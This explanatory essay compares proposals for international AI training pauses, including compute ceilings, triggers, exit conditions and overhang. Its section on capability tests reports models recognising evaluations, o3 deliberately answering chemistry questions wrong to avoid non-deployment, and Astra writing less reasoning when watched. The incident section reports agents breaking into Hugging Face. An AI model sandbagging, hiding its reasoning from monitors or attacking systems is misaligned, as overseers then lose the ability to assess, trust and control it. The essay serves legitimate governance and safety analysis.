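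According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all new training runs stop while the two governments negotiate the details, though data centres could still run existing models. Development resumes in the early 2030s, so this first pause would last between one and a few years. After that, capabilities are capped, and both countries raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when models are at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Guards, other AI models and very slow network connections keep these models inside their data centres while the models work on making superintelligence safe.

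MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project disagree most about this second stop. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, since early human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and may not be able to solve the problem quickly. Astral Codex Ten replies, in effect, that waiting is also a gamble, because arms control agreements tend to break down after a few years or decades. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips might need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but better chips and algorithms would meanwhile make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on whether one trusts a treaty to last for decades more than safeguards to contain a very capable AI.

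Plan A also includes what the group calls total research transparency. Everyone could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, such as training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments (*Total research transparency would be nice*). Data centres that serve customers would stay private. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this openness is expected to speed up safety research, let outsiders spot dangerous practices and hidden biases, and make the deal easier to enforce. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, contrasted this with companies that keep their research secret for competitive reasons. Openness would also let dozens of companies catch up, so that no small group controls the only superintelligent systems.

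Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the chips and methods that pile up during the 2030s to tinder. They would leave companies closer to building something dangerous, so if the Plan A deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than one that began today. For someone who is almost certain that the present race ends in extinction, a faster race adds little risk. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, should worry that Plan A could cause an intelligence explosion.

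The plan would enforce the deal through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the other's chips if it was willing to lose its own. A government considering breaking the deal would have to expect to lose the chips it needed for a race. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, classes this as a version of "mutual assured AI malfunction", an earlier proposal in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes at length how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but has no real procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because the countries are supposed to raise the capability ceiling together, and sooner or later one of them will consider a model safe that the other does not.

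### Chips that stop, and chips as a reward

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would be built before any decision to use it. Chip designers would build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence, or it might exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A global registry would track chips from factory to user, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities. Governments would support these measures with export controls and production quotas. If the hardware worked, chips could not complete a forbidden training run, so officials would not have to detect it in progress. According to the paper, some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to the chips.

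*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building international AI regulation on national law. Companies would notify their government before a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would help countries align their rules and would check that they apply them. As an incentive to join, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project.

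Few companies could get around such an export rule. Belfield points out that one to three companies control many of the steps in making an AI chip, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The reward of access to chips is most attractive to countries that can't make their own. China has an emerging chip industry, as Scher and colleagues note, so it needs the offer less. But American export controls deny it the best chips, so access to them would still be worth something.

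The four plans compare as follows:

| Plan | What it limits | Who must join | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that would make training more efficient | The United States and China first, then everyone | Both countries, through a council and a technical body | No end date; potentially decades |
| Plan A | All new training at first, then capabilities | The United States and China; others follow in return for benefits | Both countries together; a consortium rules on dangerous algorithms | From 2029 to 2040, with two full stops |
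| Pause button | Training above a compute ceiling | Chip-making countries first of all, then the rest | Regulators, with an expert panel to revise the ceiling | Temporarily |
| Belfield's agency | Large training runs that a regulator has not accepted | Any country that wants to import advanced chips | National regulators, under the agency's supervision | Permanently, one run at a time |

### When the same compute buys more

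Suppose that governments agree on a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and enforce it perfectly. Researchers will still find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. A training run at the ceiling after t years would then be worth

10^24 × 3^t FLOP

at the efficiency of the first year. After four years that is 81 times as much, even though nobody has broken the rule. To keep capabilities level, the governments would have to lower the ceiling to a third of its value every year. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, can do that much in about a week. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, it would take only about two years.

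Progress in training efficiency is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting the research itself. The approved list of techniques supports this, because a developer using a secret improvement in a monitored run would have to show it to the inspectors. The technical body would also test models from the monitored band and could lower the ceiling if those models were more capable than expected. This is the most complete of the four responses, but it relies on the obligation that is hardest to check. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

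Al Ramiah and colleagues would let research continue and adjust the ceiling on training compute. An expert panel would meet regularly and lower the ceiling when broad tests showed a new model matching older ones with less compute. The European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament, so such a panel need not be slow. But it could act only after somebody had trained the more efficient model. If efficiency improved gradually, the panel would have time to respond. After a sudden sevenfold gain, several developers might train far more capable models before it met. They would keep a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and this margin would also help with sudden gains.

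Belfield's proposals are the weakest against algorithmic progress. He assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on more compute, and writes that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. His compute threshold is also meant to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest training runs, and better algorithms could allow a dangerous model to be trained with far less compute than that.

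Plan A avoids the problem of more efficient algorithms for anyone who keeps the deal, because its ceiling applies to capabilities. Officials would need good tests of capability, though, and the MIRI team set its limit in FLOP because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. Plan A makes the problem worse if someone breaks the deal, because companies would publish every new algorithm before the consortium decided which ones were too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country could gain a large advantage almost at once by using the forbidden ones. This is one reason Plan A needs the threat to destroy chips, while the MIRI draft, which tries to prevent the algorithms from existing, can treat force as a last resort.

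A fixed FLOP ceiling on training might hold for only two to four years, though that is long enough for governments to negotiate something better. A halt lasting decades would need either limits on research or a reliable way to measure capabilities.

### What governments have agreed

No agreement between governments limited the training of AI models as of December 2026. The closest step came in September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue restricts which models the two countries can train.

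Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and no other government is involved. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

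In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal focused on common rules and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries, and included no limit on training.

The US-China dialogue could still lead to an agreement to limit training. Fist and Khan recommend that the United States use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A channel for incidents already covers part of the second stage in MIRI's sequence. Advance notice of major training runs is also part of that stage, and would be the first step to deal directly with training.

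## What should trigger a pause

A government that receives notice of a large training run still has to decide whether to object to it. The parties to a pause can settle much of that in advance by agreeing on a trigger. Proposals and company policies draw on five kinds:

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can observe it | How someone could game it | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Operations spent on training a model | The developer, the data centre's owner, and inspectors who can read their records | Splitting a run into parts, or finding methods that need less compute | Before or during training, whether or not the model is dangerous |
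| Failed capability test | What a model does when testers try to draw out a dangerous ability | The developer and the testers it admits | Half-hearted testing, or a model that underperforms on purpose | Once the model has the ability, ideally before it does harm |
| Measured speed-up of AI research | How fast models improve compared with an earlier period | Mainly the developer | Choosing a convenient baseline or set of tests | Months after the speed-up began, unless the rule allows forecasts |
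| Serious incident | Harm or a security breach that has already happened | The victims, the developer and sometimes the public | Hiding the incident or calling it minor | After some harm, perhaps before worse |
| Decision by a named body | The members' judgement of all the evidence | Everyone sees the decision, but perhaps not the grounds for it | Lobbying, choosing the members, or keeping information from them | Whenever enough members agree |

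### Compute totals

Al Ramiah and colleagues chose total compute as the main trigger for their pause button because officials can count operations objectively and act before a dangerous ability appears. They rejected capability tests as the main trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of. Regulatory proposals often cite thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Other measurements, such as how quickly chips can fetch data from memory, would better indicate what a cluster can train, but Al Ramiah and colleagues think these are too complicated for a clear rule.

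Training compute has become a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent since January. A compute trigger would have missed most of those gains. The Institute for Progress suggests that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, while Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold. Crossing a compute threshold is therefore a better reason to start testing a model than to conclude that it is dangerous.

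### Capability tests, and models that recognise them

Several companies already have capability thresholds for AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies cover AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind has two such thresholds, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google DeepMind listed neither as reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not think its Mythos 5.2 model is close to that threshold.

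A test can reveal an ability only if the model uses it. Developers may test half-heartedly to avoid a pause. The parties could reduce that problem by paying several outside teams according to how much ability each draws out. Higher pay for testers helps less if the model deliberately underperforms.

Evidence that models can recognise tests was already strong in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The same year, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research described a case in which OpenAI's o3 model read in a document that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions, and then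 deliberately answered some of them wrong. The researchers had set up that situation, so it shows that a model can do this but doesn't measure how often models would.

By 2026, OpenAI had released a model called Astra after testers told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Testers can also check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Astra wrote much less down when they told it that someone was reading.

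Models that hold back during tests weaken a capability trigger in one direction only. A model that breaks into a secure server during a test has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A model that doesn't break in may be unable to, or it may be holding back. Under a scheme like Alaga and Schuett's, a test that reveals a dangerous capability would still be a good reason to pause, but one that reveals none would be a weaker reason to continue. The models most likely to escape detection are also the ones that best understand what testers are looking for.

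### A measured speed-up

Anthropic's other threshold for AI research concerns the pace of improvement across models. As Zinner describes it, the company must observe or expect two years' worth of progress, at the baseline rate, in a single year. The baseline takes into account both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself.

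People who looked at much the same data in 2026 disagreed about whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2. In August, Anthropic told the public that it had not yet reached this threshold. The private version of the same risk assessment was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared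 the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

An agreement that sets a numerical trigger for a pause also needs a rule for handling uncertainty in the measurement. Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were a doubling of the growth rate, this finding would start a pause under a rule that used the upper end of the interval. It would narrowly fail to start one under a rule that used the central estimate, and a rule that used the lower end might not start one for a long time. The parties would have to choose a rule before they knew which company it would hurt.

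Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the speed-up. The Institute for Progress notes that as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. METR, however, could include Anthropic's unreleased models. The think tank CSET found that what outsiders know about how far companies have automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosure. Auditors also can't rely on asking staff. When Anthropic relied on a survey of model use in February, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

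Publishing the evidence also carries a risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a rival cannot be expected to stop its own training because of figures it cannot see. An auditor whom all the companies trust might have to review the figures for them.

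Measurements also lag behind progress, because benchmark scores reflect research that a company has already finished. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that it had once identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. When progress is twice as fast, noticing six months late allows a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting expected acceleration, but this makes the threshold depend on forecasts that outsiders can't check.

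Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A coordinated pause could use the same measurement, but the parties would have to agree that meeting the threshold requires them to pause.

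### Serious incidents

An incident persuades people who distrust forecasts and tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had to argue that an AI model might attack another company. But somebody has to notice an incident and report it. The Institute for Progress says Anthropic found three similar attacks by its own models only when it went back and checked after the OpenAI incident.

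American law would not reliably reveal such events. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether the incidents involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would cover some events that have not yet harmed anyone, including cases where an internal model shows without prompting that it can materially speed up AI research.

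An agreement would still have to define how serious an incident must be to trigger a pause. If the threshold is large financial losses, a company might suffer several break-ins without reaching it. If every unauthorised action counts, pauses could become frequent, and employees would have a reason to describe events as harmless. Some dangers may also cause no incident early enough to serve as a warning. For example, a model that can help make a biological weapon might cause no incident until somebody uses it to make one.

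### A decision by a named body

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments that link a level of capability or risk to a response. Their Institute for Progress report gives examples:

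- **Pace:** models improve from one version to the next faster than a set rate.
- **Cyber risk:** an AI system develops an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA or AES.
- **Biological risk:** someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with commercially available equipment, for less than a set investment.
- **Misalignment:** a model reaches a set result in a company's internal tests, or one or more incidents cause a set amount of harm within a set period.

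Fist and colleagues call these illustrations rather than proposals and leave the quantities blank. The examples would give very different amounts of warning. A rule about pace could trigger a pause before any particular dangerous ability appeared. The biological example, read literally, would trigger one only after someone had made a weapon, though testers might look for an earlier sign that a model could help make one.

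Crossing one of these thresholds would "trigger consideration" of moving resources away from automated AI research, but people would still decide whether to do it. The guidelines would not bind companies or the government. Fist and colleagues argue that only elected leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a shift, and that the US government lacks the institutions to advise them. They propose giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, letting it place staff inside the companies, and giving it a direct line to a senior official. Leaders would then be better informed, though a president who opposes all restrictions could still ignore the advice.

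### How many alarms would be real

Even a good test produces many false alarms when the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose that the danger is present in 2 per cent of quarters, and that a test catches 90 per cent of real cases but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe quarters. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. In 1,000 quarters, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would catch 18 of them. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the 980 safe quarters. The share of alarms that are real would be

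18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

so almost three pauses in four would be unnecessary. After a few of those, companies would probably press for a weaker test or leave the agreement.

The parties could require a positive result from a second test before they pause. If the second test were as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, both would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the dangerous quarters, or about 16 of the 20. Both would raise a false alarm in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the safe quarters, or about 2.5 of the 980. About 87 per cent of alarms would then be real, but the parties would miss nearly four of the 20 dangerous quarters instead of two.

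That calculation depends heavily on the two tests' errors being independent, which is doubtful when both examine the same model. If the developer happened to train the model on material resembling the test questions, the model might look more capable than it is on both tests. Suppose half of one test's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other test. Both tests would then raise a false alarm in about 26 of the 980 safe quarters, and even if they still both caught 81 per cent of real cases, only about 39 per cent of joint alarms would be real.

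Shared failures also undermine the opposite rule, to pause if either test raises an alarm. Two independent tests that each catch 90 per cent of dangerous cases would together catch 99 per cent. But if one test misses models because they recognise tests and hold back, the other may miss them too, and the pair would then catch little more than 90 per cent. A better second check would use different evidence, such as records of what the model has done inside the company.

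The same test's alarms are more likely to be real when danger is more common. If 20 per cent of quarters were dangerous, about 82 per cent of a single test's alarms would be real. Two people who agree on a test's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether to act on an alarm, because they start from different estimates of the danger.

### Automatic triggers and the pandemic bonds

An automatic trigger starts a pause as soon as a stated condition holds, while a discretionary trigger leaves the decision to someone who reviews the evidence. An automatic rule is fast and leaves little room for lobbying when companies have the most to lose from a pause. It also lets each company predict what its rivals will have to do. Discretion makes it possible to respond to dangers that the rule didn't anticipate and to disregard obvious false alarms. But companies can also use it to escape their commitments.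 For example, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours.

Emergency schemes in other fields have set triggers in advance. The oil agreement of the 1970s set one at a 7 per cent loss of supply. More recently, the World Bank tried to make emergency help automatic with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which opened in 2017 to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. The Bank had announced the plan after the West African Ebola epidemic and claimed that such a facility could have released $100 million in July 2014, about three months before money on that scale arrived.

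The facility had an insurance window and a smaller cash window. The insurance window could pay up to $425 million, from investors who bought bonds and took on related contracts. These investors earned high returns but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions. Donors funded the cash window, and its managers could pay out at their discretion.

Investors needed payout conditions that left officials no discretion, so the insurance window relied on published counts of cases and deaths. For Ebola, payments would start at 250 deaths and increase at 750 and 2,500, but only if the disease had also killed at least 20 people in a second country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people before it ended in June 2020. That death toll alone would have qualified for $90 million, but the insurance window paid nothing because only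 a handful of people died of Ebola in neighbouring Uganda. The discretionary cash window paid about $60 million for Ebola in Congo.

COVID-19 met the conditions, but slowly. The rules required deaths in more than one country, continued growth in cases, and a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The firm that did the calculations announced on 17 April that the outbreak had met the last condition on 31 March. The window then paid about $196 million, the most its terms allowed for a coronavirus, and the Bank divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The Bank had already announced up to $12 billion of other support on 3 March, through an ordinary decision.

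Outside reviewers had criticized the bonds and the facility before COVID-19. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail in Ebola, because the money would come too late to stop an outbreak while it was small. Brim and Wenham concluded in the *BMJ* the same year that the facility was struggling to deliver on its promise. The Bank could fairly reply that it had bought insurance against outbreaks that cross borders, and that looser conditions would have cost more. It did not replace the bonds when they matured in 2020.

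The automatic trigger worked as written, but it failed as emergency help because its conditions, though easy to verify, were slow to appear, and because the people who would lose money if it fired had to accept those conditions first. AI companies negotiating a trigger for a pause would be in a similar position, and could be expected to favour high thresholds, long measurement periods and proof of harm at more than one company.

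A pause could use both kinds of trigger in sequence. A failed capability test or a reported break-in would automatically stop the relevant work for, say, two weeks, while a named body examined other evidence and decided whether to extend the halt. With the single test in the example above, the parties would face 67 short halts in 1,000 quarters, about one every four years, and most could end quickly. The body should also be able to start a pause without an automatic trigger, just as the cash window could pay for an outbreak confined to Congo. Otherwise, a model that had learned to pass the tests would not trigger a pause until it caused an incident.

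## How a pause ends

A body that has extended a two-week halt into a long pause must decide when work may resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that earlier proposals mostly covered the restrictions, with little on how they would end. Finke assumes an agreement like the MIRI draft, in which China and NATO members accept a training ceiling. In this scenario, a few countries outside the agreement have some ability to build frontier AI, and no party can switch off another's chips, so a country that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

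A relaxation condition specifies when the parties should loosen the limits, for instance by raising the training ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. A termination condition specifies when they should end the agreement for good. Finke expects a series of gradual increases, and a high enough ceiling would amount to termination. The parties need less confidence to raise the ceiling one step than to remove the limits altogether, and they can run tests after that step.

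An agreement can also end because a country withdraws while the danger is as great as ever. Finke wants the rules to make that less likely.

### How arms and environmental treaties end

Finke examined the exit rules of eight arms control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has served its purpose. The rules cover expiry dates, extensions and countries that want to leave.

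Some agreements run for a fixed term. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, had a term of 15 years and allowed five-year extensions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about 14 years, and any party could end it for everybody with two years' notice, as Japan did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

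Other treaties have no end date but let countries withdraw. Arms control treaties usually allow this only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, but the United States and several other governments don't recognise its withdrawal. Countries can leave the Paris climate agreement without giving a reason, but must give a year's notice, which they can do only after the first three years. The United States has given that notice twice. No country has left the ozone agreements, which have similar rules.

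The negotiators of these treaties had little need for a test of whether what they restricted had become safe, because nobody expected nuclear warheads or ozone-depleting gases to become harmless. Most supporters of an AI pause do hope that developers will one day be able to build the forbidden systems safely, so they need such a test, and these treaties provide no model for one.

### Four tests for a condition

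Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** The condition should hold only when the risks have really fallen, even though companies will spend heavily to satisfy it and others may spend to keep the pause in place.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** Each country should keep a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. Without one, it is more likely to cheat.
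3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all the parties trust.
4. **Precedent.** Governments have more confidence in a condition that has worked in earlier treaties.

The order depends on what governments believe. Finke assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would care more about sovereignty and easy verification.

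### The candidate conditions

Finke grades seven options:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
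| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they aren't entirely consistent. For example, the precedent for having no condition is rated low in the paper's text but medium in its table.

An agreement that sets no condition for ending can still end, because international law lets the parties to any treaty end it unanimously. A single country would find it much harder to leave. It could argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally, perhaps because a country outside the agreement was about to overtake it, but the law accepts this argument only if nobody foresaw the change. Finke described this scenario in 2026, so a government would struggle to claim that it was unforeseen.

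A fixed time limit is easy to check, but the date is unrelated to the level of risk. Companies that expect the pause to lapse can prepare for a burst of training the day after, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty best, but its conditions are hard to verify, and governments have disagreed about whether particular withdrawals were legitimate.

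A pause could end after a period without AI-related incidents, judged by evidence that insurers and courts already collect. But years without incidents from weak models would not show that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A rule requiring no incidents might also never be satisfied, since one database lists 370 AI incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors.

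A global development project would replace the race between companies with one closely watched effort. The parties could easily see whether the project existed, but its managers would still have to decide when to slow down. If the pause could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the pause in force by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only option that Finke grades high for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The parties could appoint a council of experts and relax the limits when it approved. Finke treats expert consensus as one way of judging preparedness and doesn't grade it separately. Governments might reject the council's verdict if they worried about different dangers or were more willing to take risks than the experts, so Finke also considers giving the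 council narrower questions. One is whether researchers have proved mathematically that a class of useful AI systems meets stated safety requirements. Others are whether researchers can explain a capable model's output by a complete list of the concepts it uses, and whether determined testers can still get harmful answers out of it.

The last of these seems the most practical, but it is easy to pass too soon. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A council relying on the first result would have relaxed the limits before anyone had found the weaknesses that the public test exposed.

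The last option is to agree on the limits now and the conditions later. Governments also protected the ozone layer in two stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would set the limits first, because AI advances too fast to delay them.

### Five years, and four months' notice

Finke combines several of these options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The proposals would need the parties' approval. If the parties hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If unanimous agreement looked too hard to reach, they could name in advance a smaller group of countries whose consent would be enough.

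Any country could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and is starting to build a data centre for them. The notice period must be short enough for signatories to resume before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was twelve months, but one company had finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had notice periods shorter than four months.

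The figure assumes that the signatories notice the construction at once. If they notice after two months, the outsider finishes two months before they may resume. Builders may also get faster, so the parties would do better to review the notice period every year than to fix it in the treaty. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

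The parties may not be willing to maintain a pause for five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The countries' stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 after two years. The other side then has less time to respond and has to pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan, an economist, presents these numbers as an illustration, and they rest on assumed payoffs. Judging by this example, a five-year agreement would probably need either cheap monitoring or limits on the growth of compute.

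A notice period helps against open withdrawal. In Gan's example, a follower that gave four months' notice after two years would leave the leader about nine months instead of 5.7. The gain is less than four months because the follower's stock of chips would keep growing during the notice period, so it would catch up faster once it resumed.

### The overhang argument

Growth in compute also causes the best-known worry about how a pause ends. During a pause, progress in chips, data or algorithms can pile up unused, and people who study AI call this an overhang. The argument that it makes a pause dangerous has four premises:

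1. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause.
2. The pause ends all at once.
3. Developers then make far more capable models in a short time.
4. Such a jump is more dangerous than steady progress to the same level.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that some people use the argument to conclude that a pause would do more harm than good, and others only that it would help less than it seems to. The four premises support the weaker conclusion. To show that a pause would do more harm than good, a critic must also show that the added danger outweighs the pause's benefits, such as better safety research.

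The chip half of the first premise is plausible, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the possible effect. The example assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever developers do, and that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. Suppose that AI would take T months at full speed to get from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually everything. If developers pause for p months at the start and then return to their usual habits, they reach the end later by

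delay = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(p/12) − 1) × 2^(−T/12)] months

If development would take 18 months without a pause (T = 18), a one-year pause delays its completion by only 5.2 months, because developers would then need only about 11 months to finish. The same formula gives a delay of 43 months for a five-year pause, after which they would need only one month. Gan used the example for a one-year pause, and five years stretches it well beyond that, but the result shows why the worry grows with the length of a pause. If compute stood still during the pause, development would still take 18 months afterwards.

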